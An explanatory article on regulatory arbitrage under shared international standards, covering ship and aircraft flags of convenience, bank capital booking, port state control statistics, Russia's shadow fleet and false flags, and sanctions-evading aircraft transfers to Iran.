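# Regulatory arbitrage, flags of convenience and uneven national enforcement of shared standards

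## Shared rules, national enforcement and the ways around them

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule or a weaker enforcer applies to it, while the activity changes little. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes its target as the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal or regulatory treatment. A shipowner who swaps one country's flag for another's can keep carrying the same cargo on the same route, but a different government becomes responsible for checking the hull and the lifeboats.

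Regulatory arbitrage matters a good deal for shared standards, which are rules that several countries agree on and each must then put into its own law and enforce. Aviation, shipping and banking all depend on them. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects governments and companies to balance the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmented national rules, perhaps by forming clubs of countries with similar interests.

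### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency, founded in 1944, through which 193 countries cooperate on international flight. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is a United Nations agency with 176 member states. According to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is responsible for the safety and security of international shipping and for preventing pollution from ships. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets minimum standards for banks. It has 45 members (central banks and supervisory authorities) from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations* by the Polish financial supervisor KNF.

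None of these bodies can ground an airline, detain a ship or close a bank. ICAO calls the interpretation and implementation of its standards a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of state authorities. A treaty adopted at IMO has no effect on ships until a government passes its own legislation. The Basel arrangement is even less binding. Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority, its decisions have no legal force, and it relies on its members to keep their commitments.

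Enforcement is left to states partly because they have the inspectors, the courts and the power to seize property, and few governments would hand these to a foreign inspectorate. Many more will sign a common text if they keep control of enforcement at home. This division of labour therefore leads to wide membership but uneven enforcement. IMO's *Implementation, Control and Coordination* reports that some countries lack the expertise, experience and resources to apply the conventions properly, and that casualty rates and detentions differ sharply between the flags of states with a well-staffed maritime administration and those without one.

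Permissive enforcement here means that a country has adequate rules on paper but its national authority does not or cannot apply them. When a state's rules themselves differ from an ICAO standard, Article 38 of the aviation convention requires the state to report the difference, so that pilots and airlines can find out about it. A gap between a country's law and its practice is harder to see because someone has to inspect for it.

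### What a firm can move

A firm that wants a different enforcer can change its legal address, change where it records its business, or move the business itself. These options differ greatly in cost.

The legal address of a ship or an aircraft is its registration. The country that registers it, called the state of registry, must oversee its safety. Some countries run open registries, which accept foreign owners. A registration with little real connection to the owner is called a flag of convenience, though ICAO uses the phrase more narrowly, for registration chosen to escape oversight. A company's legal address is its place of incorporation. American companies can incorporate in any state, even one where they do no business (*How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Changing the registration or place of incorporation leaves nearly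 everything else where it was.

Other governments may still have some authority over a ship or aircraft after it changes registry. Under port state control, a country inspects foreign ships that enter its ports. An airline is licensed by the state of the operator, which may differ from the state where its aircraft are registered. This split can add a second check, but it can also blur responsibility. One international conference asked ICAO to clarify which state or states are responsible for safety oversight when airlines operate across many countries.

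A bank books a trade or a loan by recording it in the accounts of a particular legal entity, and the choice of entity decides whose rules apply. A trader in London can agree a deal with a client in Paris and book it in a subsidiary somewhere else. Both the home supervisor, where the bank has its headquarters, and the host supervisor, where it does the business, then have an interest in the deal.

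Moving the activity itself means moving people, plant or data centres. For AI, the plant is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. This stretches the definition of arbitrage, since the activity does change, but economists count it. Lamoreaux's *Antitrust Regulation* uses "regulatory arbitrage" for business activity that shifts to another jurisdiction because regulation costs less there. People usually have this kind of move in mind when a company threatens to leave.

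### What a state can do

Governments can also ease a shared standard themselves, without any firm relocating. They can delay it. Members of the Basel Committee commit to applying its standards within a timeframe that the Committee sets, but no court enforces the deadlines, and several governments have missed them for parts of Basel III, the package of bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Governments can also enact a weaker version of the standard. The Committee's Charter allows some departure from the literal text where a country cannot avoid it, but the country should then seek "the greatest possible equivalence" of standards and outcomes. Countries may always enact stricter rules, because the standards are minimums. The Committee grades members' rules against the agreed text in its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP).

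Bank capital shows how quiet dilution can be. A capital requirement is the loss-absorbing funding a bank must hold, set as a share of its assets weighted by risk. Take a loan of €100 million with a risk weight of 100% and a requirement of 8%:

€100 million × 100% × 8% = €8 million

Under a shared 8% capital requirement, a bank that makes a €100 million loan with a risk weight of 100% must fund at least €8 million of it with money that can absorb losses, such as shareholders' equity, and may borrow the rest. If a national law sets the risk weight for such loans at 75%, the bank needs only €6 million, although the 8% requirement is the same. A bank elsewhere could get the same reduction by booking the loan in that country, if its home supervisor let it.

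The saving is the same whether a firm shifts its address to avoid a shared rule or its own government delays or dilutes that rule, but the two cases need different remedies. More inspections or closer scrutiny of subsidiaries may catch a firm that has shifted its address. They do nothing about a bank whose government has weakened the rule, because that bank is obeying its national law. The two practices also reinforce each other, since a firm that can credibly threaten to leave may get the delay or dilution without leaving.

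### When moving pays

A firm gains by moving if

*C* > *M* + *R* + *P*

where *C* is the compliance cost it escapes, *M* the cost of moving, *R* the revenue it loses where governments refuse it access (more exactly, the profit on that revenue), and *P* the penalties it can expect, which is the size of a fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

The figures in this example are invented. A company spends €10 million a year complying with a safety rule that applies to every company registered in country A. Registering in country B instead would cost €2 million a year in lawyers' and registry fees. Country A lets foreign companies sell to its customers, so the company would lose no revenue. There is a 5% chance that A's authorities would treat the new registration as a sham and impose a fine of €20 million, which makes an expected penalty of €1 million. The company escapes €10 million,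 takes on €3 million, and ends up €7 million a year better off. (If the rule applied to factories located in A, and a new factory in B cost the equivalent of €30 million a year, the company would stay put.)

Now country A rewrites the rule as a market-access condition, which covers any company that sells there, wherever its head office is. Sales in A earn the company €50 million a year before the cost of compliance. If it registers in B but keeps selling in A, it still has to comply and has wasted €2 million. If it stops selling in A, it saves €10 million but loses €50 million. Moving to B is no longer worthwhile, even though the rule is no less strict and B's terms are as favourable as before.

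The company would again do better not to comply if A's market were small or its enforcement weak. If sales in A earned only €6 million, the company would lose less by abandoning them than by spending €10 million on complying. Suppose instead that it sells there without complying, and the authorities have a 10% chance of catching it and fining it €20 million. The expected penalty is €2 million, far below the cost of complying. At that rate of detection, the fine would have to exceed €100 million to make compliance worthwhile, unless A was also ready to shut the company out. Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that a regulator needs the capacity both to detect violations and to punish them, and gives the EU's data-protection fines of 4% of global revenue as an example of a penalty large enough to deter.

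Banking offers some evidence that a rule's point of attachment matters in practice. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2016), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Action*, found that foreign banks lent more to a country's households and companies when it tightened capital requirements, but not when it tightened lending standards. A likely explanation is that a capital requirement attaches to the bank, so a foreign bank can escape it, while a lending standard attaches to the loan. The extra foreign lending is an example of leakage, which is the share of a rule's intended effect that is undone because activity moves to those the rule does not bind. In an invented example, if domestic banks cut their lending by €100 million and foreign banks added €30 million, leakage would be 30%.

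### Down to the weakest or up to the strictest

The discussion so far has treated the rules as fixed while firms move. But governments can see firms moving, and there is a long-running debate about how they respond.

The pessimistic view is that governments race to the bottom. *The Race to the Middle* (Magnuson, 2020) sets out the argument. Governments want companies within their borders for the fees, taxes and jobs they bring, so each offers slightly lighter rules than its neighbour. The neighbour then loosens its own rules, and all of them end up with laxer rules than are good for their citizens, even if nobody involved is stupid or corrupt. The revenue can be a large share of a government's budget. In 2016, Delaware raised $1.21 billion from franchise taxes, entity fees and corporate income taxes, which was 31% of the state's net budgetary revenue.

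The argument is strongest when the people who choose the jurisdiction do not bear the harm. For example, managers may pick a state whose law protects them at the shareholders' expense, or a factory's smoke may drift over the border. Critics have attacked the environmental version in particular. The legal scholar Peter Swire replied that significant failures would be likely if the US federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards and left the states to compete.

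The optimists reply that companies benefit from good rules rather than from having none. In one of Magnuson's illustrations, a food company that moves to a place without health codes gives its customers reason to doubt its food. Investors likewise pay less for shares in a company whose managers answer to nobody. This is a standard explanation of why foreign companies list on American stock exchanges, where stricter rules reassure shareholders. Competition between jurisdictions also helps people learn which rules work. In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis praised the American system for letting a single state serve as a "laboratory" for new policies, which is useful when nobody knows what the right rule is, as is often the case with a new technology. But Brandeis added that the experiment should go ahead "without risk to the rest of the country", a condition that a lax flag state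 does not meet when its tankers break up off other countries' coasts.

Another argument is that rules tend to move towards those of the strictest large market. Writers also call this a race to the top, although a stricter rule need not be a better one. The political scientist David Vogel named it the California effect, after the state's car-emission standards, which Congress adopted for the whole country in 1990. Bradford (2014) extended the idea to the EU as the "Brussels effect" in *Exporting Standards*. Foreign companies must meet EU rules to sell in the EU, and they rarely want to give up that market. Once a company makes a compliant product, selling it everywhere is often cheaper than running two production lines. The company may then lobby its own government to impose the same rule on its domestic rivals.

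Bradford's theory depends on five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator capable, and the government willing to be strict. The target of the regulation must be unable to move away, and companies must have a reason not to make different versions for different places. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) explained the fourth condition by saying that consumers are not mobile, while capital can go elsewhere when regulation becomes cumbersome. The theory therefore applies much less to bank capital than to food safety or privacy.

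Whether AI regulation produces a California effect may depend on the rule. Josephson, writing before governments had regulated AI in earnest, put the chance at about 80% for a rule on models trained on Californians' personal data, because developers would find it very hard to separate that data from the rest. The estimate was about 20% for a rule triggered by the amount of computation used to train a model, partly because the rule lacked public support and partly because a developer could copy a half-trained model and finish two versions.

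The downward and upward accounts are partly compatible. The condition for moving suggests that rules tied to registration or booking are exposed to downward pressure, while rules tied to sale in a large market are more resistant to it. The best survey of how often either race happens is *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016), which reviews research on labour, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance. A race requires firms to migrate in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules with the aim of affecting that migration. The survey found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. More often, local politics produces a patchwork of different rules, and where rules do converge, it is usually because governments harmonised them on purpose or copied each other.

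By Lamoreaux's account, the survey grew out of an exchange with the congressman Barney Frank at a conference in 2008. Frank described how effectively businesses protested against proposed rules by claiming that the cost would force them to move. Lamoreaux asked whether legislators could assess such claims, and Frank answered that they needed scholars for that sort of thing. Actual cases turned out to be rare, which surprised both authors and is a good reason to discount a threat to leave until someone has worked through the costs. This doesn't settle the matter for every industry, because the four fields surveyed did not include shipping, where changing the legal address is cheap.

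Houston, Lin and Ma, however, found strong evidence in *Regulatory arbitrage and international bank flows* that banks had transferred funds to markets with fewer regulations. The link was significantly stronger when the money went to a developed country with strong property and creditor rights. Banks seem to have wanted lighter rules in places where they could still expect to get their money back.

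## Ships: open registries and port inspections

Shipowners have been switching flags to escape rules at home for about a century. In 1922 the American company United American Lines moved two passenger liners to the Panamanian flag because Prohibition barred American ships from serving alcohol. Other American owners followed because Panama did not make them hire American crews or pay American wages. Liberia opened its own register in 1948, under a maritime law that the former US secretary of state Edward Stettinius had helped to prepare. By the late 1960s Liberia's register had overtaken Britain's as the largest in the world.

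The phrase "flag of convenience" spread through a campaign that the International Transport Workers' Federation, a union body, began against the practice in 1948. Owners and registries prefer the term "open registry". The federation's list of flags of convenience included 42 countries in 2022, according to SafeSeas, a research network on maritime security.

### The genuine link

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) lets each state decide which ships may fly its flag, but Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Article 94 lists the flag state's duties. The state must keep a register of its ships and exercise effective control over them. It must also have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, ensure that the officers are competent, and hold an inquiry after a serious accident.

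The convention does not define a genuine link. A separate 1986 treaty would have required nationals of the flag state to take part in owning or crewing its ships, but it let each country decide how much and has never come into force. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea weakened the requirement further in 1999, in a case about Guinea's arrest of the tanker *Saiga*. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but its owner was Cypriot, its manager Scottish, its charterer Swiss and its crew Ukrainian. Guinea argued that there was no genuine link, but the tribunal ruled that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties and gives other states no grounds for challenging a registration.

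A government that thinks a flag state is neglecting those duties may report the facts to that state, which must then investigate. If the flag state does nothing, the convention has no body that can compel it to act.

### What the owner and the registry gain

A British government inquiry listed the typical features of these registries in 1970, and SafeSeas still uses the list. Foreigners may own the ships and crew them, registration is easy, and local tax on shipping income is low or absent. The registering country is small, so modest charges on a large tonnage make a difference to its budget. It also has neither the power nor the administration to impose rules on the owners.

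Any shipowner benefits from low taxes and a free choice of crew. Light inspection and anonymity are most useful to owners with something to hide or a ship in poor repair. A shell company, combined with a registry that asks few questions, can provide that anonymity. Respectable and disreputable owners therefore want somewhat different things from a flag, and different registries have come to serve them.

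Open registries earn fees from the ships they register. At a hypothetical rate of 10 US cents per ton of carrying capacity, Liberia's current fleet would bring in about $45 million a year. The state seldom keeps all of this money. *Flags of Convenience*, by the campaign group NGO Shipbreaking Platform, reports that private companies, often based in another country, run most of these registries and typically share the profits with the government. Liberia's operator, LISCR, has its offices in Virginia. A large register also gives a country more influence over shipping rules, because IMO conventions take effect only once countries with a set share of the world fleet have ratified them. Shipowners' choice of flag therefore affects which countries have that influence.

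The three largest open registries hold about 45% of the world fleet's 2.5 billion deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity). On 1 January 2026 Liberia had 447 million tons, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport*, from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD. *SSMR Vol. 08*, from the German shipping institute ISL, put the share of the ten largest open registries at 55%. Greek companies own more tonnage than those of any other country, but only 789 merchant ships fly the Greek flag. The share of world tonnage sailing under a foreign flag has risen from about 22% in 1970 to more than 70% today.

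### How port inspection works

Ships normally have to call at ports to make money, and there another government can inspect them. In 1982, European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) to make use of this power. It now has 28 members, including Canada, although the others suspended Russia in May 2022. Inspectors apply the same international conventions that the flag state should already have enforced.

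A shared database assigns every ship a risk profile based on its type, age, record and flag, the company that manages it, and the classification society (a private surveying body) that certified it. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, standard ones about once a year, and low-risk ones every two or three years. To qualify as low risk, and so lose less time in port to inspections, a ship needs a flag that is on the Paris MoU's white list and has been through an IMO audit.

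The inspector boards the ship, checks its certificates and general condition, and inspects it more closely if something seems wrong. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections during the year, 9,879 of which found at least one deficiency. The most common deficiencies involved fire safety. When a defect makes the ship unfit to sail, the inspector detains it until the owner has fixed the problem, or lets it go to an agreed repair yard. During a detention, the owner earns nothing from the ship but still has to pay wages and loan payments. There were 688 detentions in 2025, or 4.18% of inspections, up from 4.03% the year before.

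The final sanction is a ban from all the members' ports. The Paris MoU imposed 19 bans in 2025 and 45 over the three years from 2023. Repeated detentions led to 33 of the 45 bans, failure to arrive at the repair yard led to 11, and sailing while under detention led to one.

The Paris MoU also publishes each flag's record over three years, sorting flags into white, grey and black lists. The sorting uses a statistical test with an allowable detention rate *p* of 7%. For a flag with *N* inspections, the two limits are

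*Np* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*Np*(1 − *p*)))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. The term after the ± sign allows for chance. Panama had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025, so a 7% detention rate would have meant about 401 detentions. The allowance for chance is about 32, so the limits are 433 and 369. Panama had 338 detentions, which puts it on the white list.

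The following figures are for inspections in 2025. The lists, which took effect in July 2026, cover the three years to 2025.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | Paris MoU list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 548 | 10 | 1.8% | White |
| Malta | 1,225 | 33 | 2.7% | White |
| Bahamas | 512 | 16 | 3.1% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% | White |
| Greece | 168 | 6 | 3.6% | White |
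| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% | White |
| Sierra Leone | 59 | 3 | 5.1% | Grey |
| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% | White |
| Palau | 146 | 21 | 14.4% | Black |
| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% | Black |
| Tanzania | 85 | 24 | 28.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 35 | 12 | 34.3% | Black |

### Are open registries unsafe?

These figures don't support a general claim that open registration means unsafe ships. The Marshall Islands had a lower detention rate than Greece, a traditional maritime country. The worst performers also accept foreign owners, so performance varies far more among open registries than between the largest of them and the traditional flags. The shipowners' own association reaches a similar conclusion, though its members use these flags and have an interest in the result. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers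 each have at most one potential negative indicator out of 19 in the association's latest table.

The white list is a fairly lenient standard, however. Liberia and Panama both had detention rates above the 2025 average and still qualified comfortably, because the test compares their rates with 7%. Small flags have more trouble qualifying. India had one detention in 45 inspections but is on the grey list, because so few inspections cannot rule out chance. Detention rates also depend on the makeup of the fleet. Inspectors detained 6.8% of the general cargo ships they examined but only 2% of the container ships, so a register full of old general cargo ships will look worse than one full of new container ships, however well its own surveyors work.

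Elizabeth DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* (2006), a book on open registries, found that standards had ended up somewhere in the middle rather than being driven to the bottom by competition for ships. Many open registries had raised their standards, though usually not to the level of the traditional maritime states. They did so mainly when others could exclude substandard ships from something their owners wanted, and port inspection was one of the main examples.

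Panama's recent behaviour fits that account. Its authorities found that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers more than 15 years old made up over 70% of detentions of Panama-flagged ships between 2023 and mid-2025. Panama then set age limits and removed tankers involved in sanctioned trade, and its fleet shrank by 1.9%, Lloyd's List reported. Panama was on the Paris MoU's grey list at the time and has since moved up to the white list. Large registries now advertise their white-list standing along with their prices, according to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026). In the earlier condition for moving, port inspection raised *R*, the revenue an owner loses by choosing a bad flag.

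The effect of inspections on accidents is harder to establish. The equivalent body for the Asia-Pacific region, the Tokyo MoU, carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. In *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, it credits its inspections with a fall in casualties, citing a strong correlation between casualties and the detention rate. But newer ships and better navigation equipment could have reduced both casualties and detentions.

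The pressure from port inspections also fades when an owner is about to scrap a ship, because the owner no longer needs the ports and a bad detention record matters little. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform found that Saint Kitts and Nevis, Comoros and Palau sell cheap, short-term "last voyage" registrations for ships on their way to the scrapyard. The buyer doesn't even need a shell company there. Many of these ships end up on beaches in South Asia, where workers break them up by hand.

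### Expelled ships and false flags

Oil sanctions have created a much larger group of ships with little need for European ports. Russia's "shadow fleet" consists mostly of old tankers with obscure owners, which carry Russian oil outside the reach of Western sanctions. In October 2026 it included 184 active tankers, 93% of them more than 15 years old, according to the *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research institute.

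These tankers once relied on ordinary open registries. Under pressure from the EU, Britain and the United States, Barbados and Palau removed all the sanctioned shadow tankers on their books, and Panama removed almost two-thirds of its own, as CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026), from a research group on energy and clean air, recounts. Some ships went to weaker registries such as Comoros and Gambia. When those closed too, many turned to false flags, which means that they claimed a registration the country had never granted. (Some aircraft fly on false registrations as well.)

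A false flag may require only a forged certificate, but some fraudsters set up an entire registry. *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) carries an IMO statement describing convincing websites whose operators pose as a country's maritime administration. *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags* (Company of Master Mariners of Australia) summarises a note by IMO's secretariat ahead of a meeting in April 2026. According to the note, landlocked Malawi discovered a fake Malawi Ship Registry and reported it to Interpol, and 13 tankers were still claiming Tonga's flag although Tonga had closed its international register in 2002. Of the 529 ships in the note, 356 had no classification society to vouch for their condition. The most common false flags were those of Comoros, with 83 ships, and Guyana, with 74.

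*IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the count had reached 587 by late November, up nearly 11% since April. Among Russia's shadow tankers, however, the number fell from a peak of 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026, which CREA attributes to European navies and coastguards detaining falsely flagged ships. The two counts cover different fleets and periods, and tankers linked to Iran may account for part of the difference. FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026) reports that the maritime data firm Windward found 278 Iran-linked ships using fake identities in the three months to early November 2026.

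Many of the Russian tankers took another flag. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 vessels joined Russia's own register, and 87% of them were already under sanctions. Other tankers keep changing flags. Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea. Twenty of them had come from the registries of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 have already left, mostly for Russia's. Because registration is so cheap, closing one registry works for only a few months.

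IMO has known about the fraud since 2017, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported some 73 ships misusing its flag. According to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*, the organisation now marks such ships "false flag" in its public database until they register elsewhere. In April 2026 its Legal Committee approved registration guidelines, which advise registries to identify a ship's real owner, check its permanent IMO number and insurance, confirm that its previous registry has deleted it, and supervise any private company that runs the register.

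The guidelines are voluntary, and delegates did not fully agree on whether registries should check national sanctions lists, according to LISCR's *LEG 113 meeting summary*. LISCR operates Liberia's registry, so it has an interest in separating fraud from open registration. The guidelines should help an honest registry with few staff, but they won't deter someone who invents a registry. The database mark probably does more against invented registries, since a port inspector or insurer anywhere can look up the ship.

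### Ships that stay away from the inspectors

Port inspectors can check only ships that call at their ports. The Paris MoU says that substandard ships increasingly pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping. A tanker can load at a Russian port on the Baltic, sail past Denmark and through the English Channel, and unload in India. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters, and on the high seas, with few exceptions, only the flag state has jurisdiction over a ship. China and India, the main identified destinations for the shadow fleet's oil, belong to port inspection agreements of their own, but they also want the oil.

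Most of this fleet does not appear in the inspection figures. In October 2026, Russia's flag accounted for 44% of the shadow fleet's shipments, Sierra Leone's for 19% and Equatorial Guinea's for 11%. Yet Paris MoU inspectors examined only four Russian-flagged ships in 2025 and detained none. They recorded no inspections of ships flagged in Equatorial Guinea. Sierra Leone's place on the grey list is based on 172 inspections, which covered only ships that called at members' ports.

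European governments have begun to board ships at sea instead. Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention allows a warship to board a vessel that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, and a ship under a false flag has none. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force boarded the sanctioned tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless. But proving that a flag is false may not stop the voyage. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reported that EU personnel found the tanker *Midag* flying a false flag in the Mediterranean in November and let it sail on.

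A real registration removes that ground for boarding, even if the flag state does little else for the ship. More than half of the vessels that joined Russia's register had flown at least one false flag since being sanctioned. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean while carrying 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas, and it drifted for more than a month. CREA reports that Russia sent no salvage operation and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship.

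## Aircraft: registration in countries with weak oversight

Aircraft owners, like shipowners, can choose a lax registry. But an aircraft has to land within hours, so it cannot avoid foreign inspectors as a shadow-fleet tanker can.

### How the Chicago Convention divides the work

Article 17 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, ICAO's founding treaty, signed in Chicago in 1944, gives an aircraft the nationality of the state that registers it. Under Article 18, an aircraft can have only one valid registration at a time. It may move to another register under procedures that Article 19 leaves to national law. Ormsbee's *Unlawful Seizure* (2023) explains that, in practice, the new registry almost always waits for a statement that the old one has removed the aircraft.

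The state of registry issues the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness and the crew's licences, or accepts those issued by another state. An aircraft must carry these documents on international flights. Article 33 obliges other states to recognise them as long as the issuing state has kept to ICAO's minimum standards. This rule allows a Kenyan airliner to land in Tokyo without a Japanese engineer examining it first. But it also means that other states accept certificates from a careless registry until somebody challenges them.

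The state of the operator licenses an airline through an air operator certificate and supervises how it runs its flights and organises its maintenance. The country that registered an aircraft is responsible for its airworthiness. A single authority does both jobs when an airline flies aircraft from its own country's register, but leasing can split them between two countries. If an airline rents a foreign-registered aircraft without a crew (a dry lease), the airline's country is the state of the operator, but the country of registration remains responsible for airworthiness. If the aircraft comes with a crew (a wet lease), the state of the operator is usually the country that licensed the company renting it out, though the terms of the lease can change that.

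Suppose a leasing company registers a jet in country A and rents it without a crew to an airline from country B, which bases it in country C. Country A must make sure the jet is airworthy, but the jet never goes there. A's inspectors would have to fly to C to see it, at A's expense, and might find that a repair shop in a fourth country had done the last major overhaul. B's inspectors know the airline and its manuals, but they did not issue the jet's airworthiness certificate and cannot withdraw it. Each authority may assume that the other is checking the jet, and perhaps nobody is checking it if A is a small country that registered the jet for the fee.

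Article 16 of the Chicago Convention also gives some power to the country where a foreign aircraft lands or departs, which may search the aircraft and inspect its papers. A study that ICAO presented to its governing Council in June 2005 described the limits of this power. A valid certificate does not prove that an aircraft is airworthy, because a fault can develop after the registry has issued it. Crews also did not have to carry a copy of the air operator certificate at the time, so an inspector might not know which state had licensed the airline. A state may detain a damaged foreign aircraft, but it has less discretion than a port inspector detaining a ship. It must tell the state of registry at once and give it the information it needs to judge whether the aircraft can fly.

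### Passing oversight to the operator's country

The convention's remedy is Article 83 bis, an amendment that took effect in 1997. It allows the state of registry to transfer some or all of its safety duties for a leased aircraft to the state of the operator. In the example, A could transfer responsibility for the airworthiness certificate and crew licences to B, whose inspectors already deal with the airline. Other countries would then know which country to contact about the jet.

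By March 2005, only 34 of ICAO's more than 180 member states were party to agreements transferring oversight of aircraft, and 114 such agreements were in force. ICAO's study concluded that "numerous aircraft of all types all over the world" still had oversight split between countries. Newer totals are hard to find, and the number of agreements is a poor guide to how many aircraft they cover, because a single agreement between Bermuda and Russia came to cover hundreds of airliners.

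Article 83 bis has two weaknesses. It is voluntary, so a registry that profits from lax oversight has no reason to sign. It also helps only if the state of the operator can oversee the aircraft competently. ICAO audited 181 states between March 1999 and July 2004 and found that many fell short on crew licensing, aircraft operation or airworthiness. Many of the significant deficiencies remained when the auditors returned. Transferring oversight from a distant authority to an incompetent one would clarify who was responsible but would not make the aircraft safer.

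Some applicants for air operator certificates were also hard to supervise. A few states told ICAO about companies that had only a "corporate skeleton" and proposed to bring in nearly everything else from abroad, including aircraft and crews.

### Two kinds of flag of convenience

The 2005 study divided aircraft under flags of convenience into two groups. Owners of aircraft in the first group choose a foreign register for fiscal reasons, such as lower tax. ICAO thought this need not be a serious problem if the states concerned arranged proper oversight, for example under Article 83 bis. Owners of aircraft in the second group choose a register because it has little or no economic or technical oversight. ICAO considered this a major safety problem and has since reserved the phrase "flag of convenience" for it.

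The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), the union body behind the campaign against flags of convenience at sea, argues in *Flags of convenience in civil aviation* that ICAO's definition is too narrow because it ignores airlines that shop around for labour law. The paper's main example is the low-cost carrier Norwegian Air Shuttle, which registered long-haul aircraft in Ireland, hired pilots for its Asian flights through an agency in Singapore, and ran those flights from Bangkok with local cabin crew. On a wage index that set New York at 100, Oslo stood at 119 and Bangkok at 15. Norwegian and American unions asked the US government to refuse the airline's Irish subsidiary a permit, but the government granted one in December 2016.

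The union has an interest in protecting its members' pay, and its example is weak evidence of a safety problem, because Ireland has a competent aviation authority and Norwegian's pilots held European licences. ICAO has good reason to leave such cases out if the question is whether anyone qualified is inspecting the aircraft. They are still regulatory arbitrage in the ordinary sense, because the airline flew much the same routes under looser employment rules.

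Labour rules and safety rules also overlap, because a tired cabin crew is a hazard in an emergency. ICAO's division tends to hide this overlap. In 2011 a staff member at Jetstar, the low-cost airline of Australia's Qantas, complained of fatigue from back-to-back long-haul flights. According to the complaint, Australian crew could refuse such rosters, but their colleagues based in Thailand did not have the same right.

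### Viktor Bout's cargo fleet

The best-known fleet in ICAO's second group belonged to Viktor Bout, a former Soviet military officer. In the 1990s he acquired old Soviet-built freighters and flew them around Africa and the Middle East, first from Ostend in Belgium and later from Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates. In 2000 and 2001, UN Security Council expert panels monitoring sanctions on Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia reported that Bout's aircraft had carried weapons to forces under embargo. They described a network of more than 50 aircraft and many companies. Bout has always denied trafficking arms.

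Bout's main company, Air Cess, used the Liberian register. According to the Sierra Leone panel's report of December 2000, the register appealed to owners because they could set up a Liberian company in about a day, keep its offices in another country, and leave the shareholders' names off the file. Some of the fleet was also registered in Swaziland. When Swaziland found irregularities in the papers and struck aircraft off, Bout's companies turned to the registers of the Central African Republic and Equatorial Guinea. The same crew could keep flying a freighter from the same base under new registration letters and a new company name.

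Lax inspection must have saved Bout money on old aircraft, but the secrecy that weak registries gave him probably mattered more. An embargo monitor who noted an aircraft's registration at an airstrip had to ask the government that issued it who the owner was. A government with poor records might not know, and by the time it answered, the aircraft could have a new registration.

In March 2001, Security Council Resolution 1343 demanded that Liberia ground every aircraft on its register until it had updated the records and told the Council who owned each one. The demand applied only to Liberia, and no aviation authority put Bout out of business. Thai police arrested him in Bangkok in 2008 after an American sting operation, and a New York jury convicted him in 2011 of conspiring to sell weapons.

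### Five Boeing 777s

Unlike Bout, who needed registers that would tolerate a working fleet for years, a group of intermediaries in 2025 needed one only long enough to deliver five Boeing 777-200ERs to Iran, which American sanctions bar from buying Boeing aircraft. Singapore Airlines had bought the jets in the early 2000s, and its Thai affiliate NokScoot had flown them until the pandemic. Most of their later route is known from the aviation data service ch-aviation and a statement by Madagascar's regulator.

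| Period | Register | Where the aircraft were |
|---|---|---|
| After NokScoot closed | Singapore | In storage at Alice Springs, Australia |
| From September 2023 to March 2024 | United States, for the Florida company Ion Aviation | Moved in stages to Lanzhou, China |
| From late March 2024 | Unknown | Exported to Hong Kong, according to ch-aviation |
| From 17 January to April 2025 | Madagascar, on provisional permits | Lanzhou |
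| From April to 15 July 2025 | None valid, according to Madagascar | At least one in Jakarta, later all five in Siem Reap, Cambodia |
| After 15 July 2025 | Iran | Iran |

The Malagasy permits went to UDAAN Aviation, a start-up that said it would use the jets for its own airline. ch-aviation linked it to a company in Antananarivo whose listed business included air transport, exporting spices and selling tractors. The regulator says it issued the permits only so that UDAAN could fly the aircraft to Kenya for maintenance. The permits were also subject to physical inspections, according to IntelliNews' *Iran acquires Boeing jets through Madagascar paper trail amid sanctions* (2025). The jets never went to Madagascar. Malagasy investigators believe the registrations were meant to get the jets through international airspace, according to Al-Monitor's *How five Boeing 777s linked Madagascar's power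 elite to Iran* (2026).

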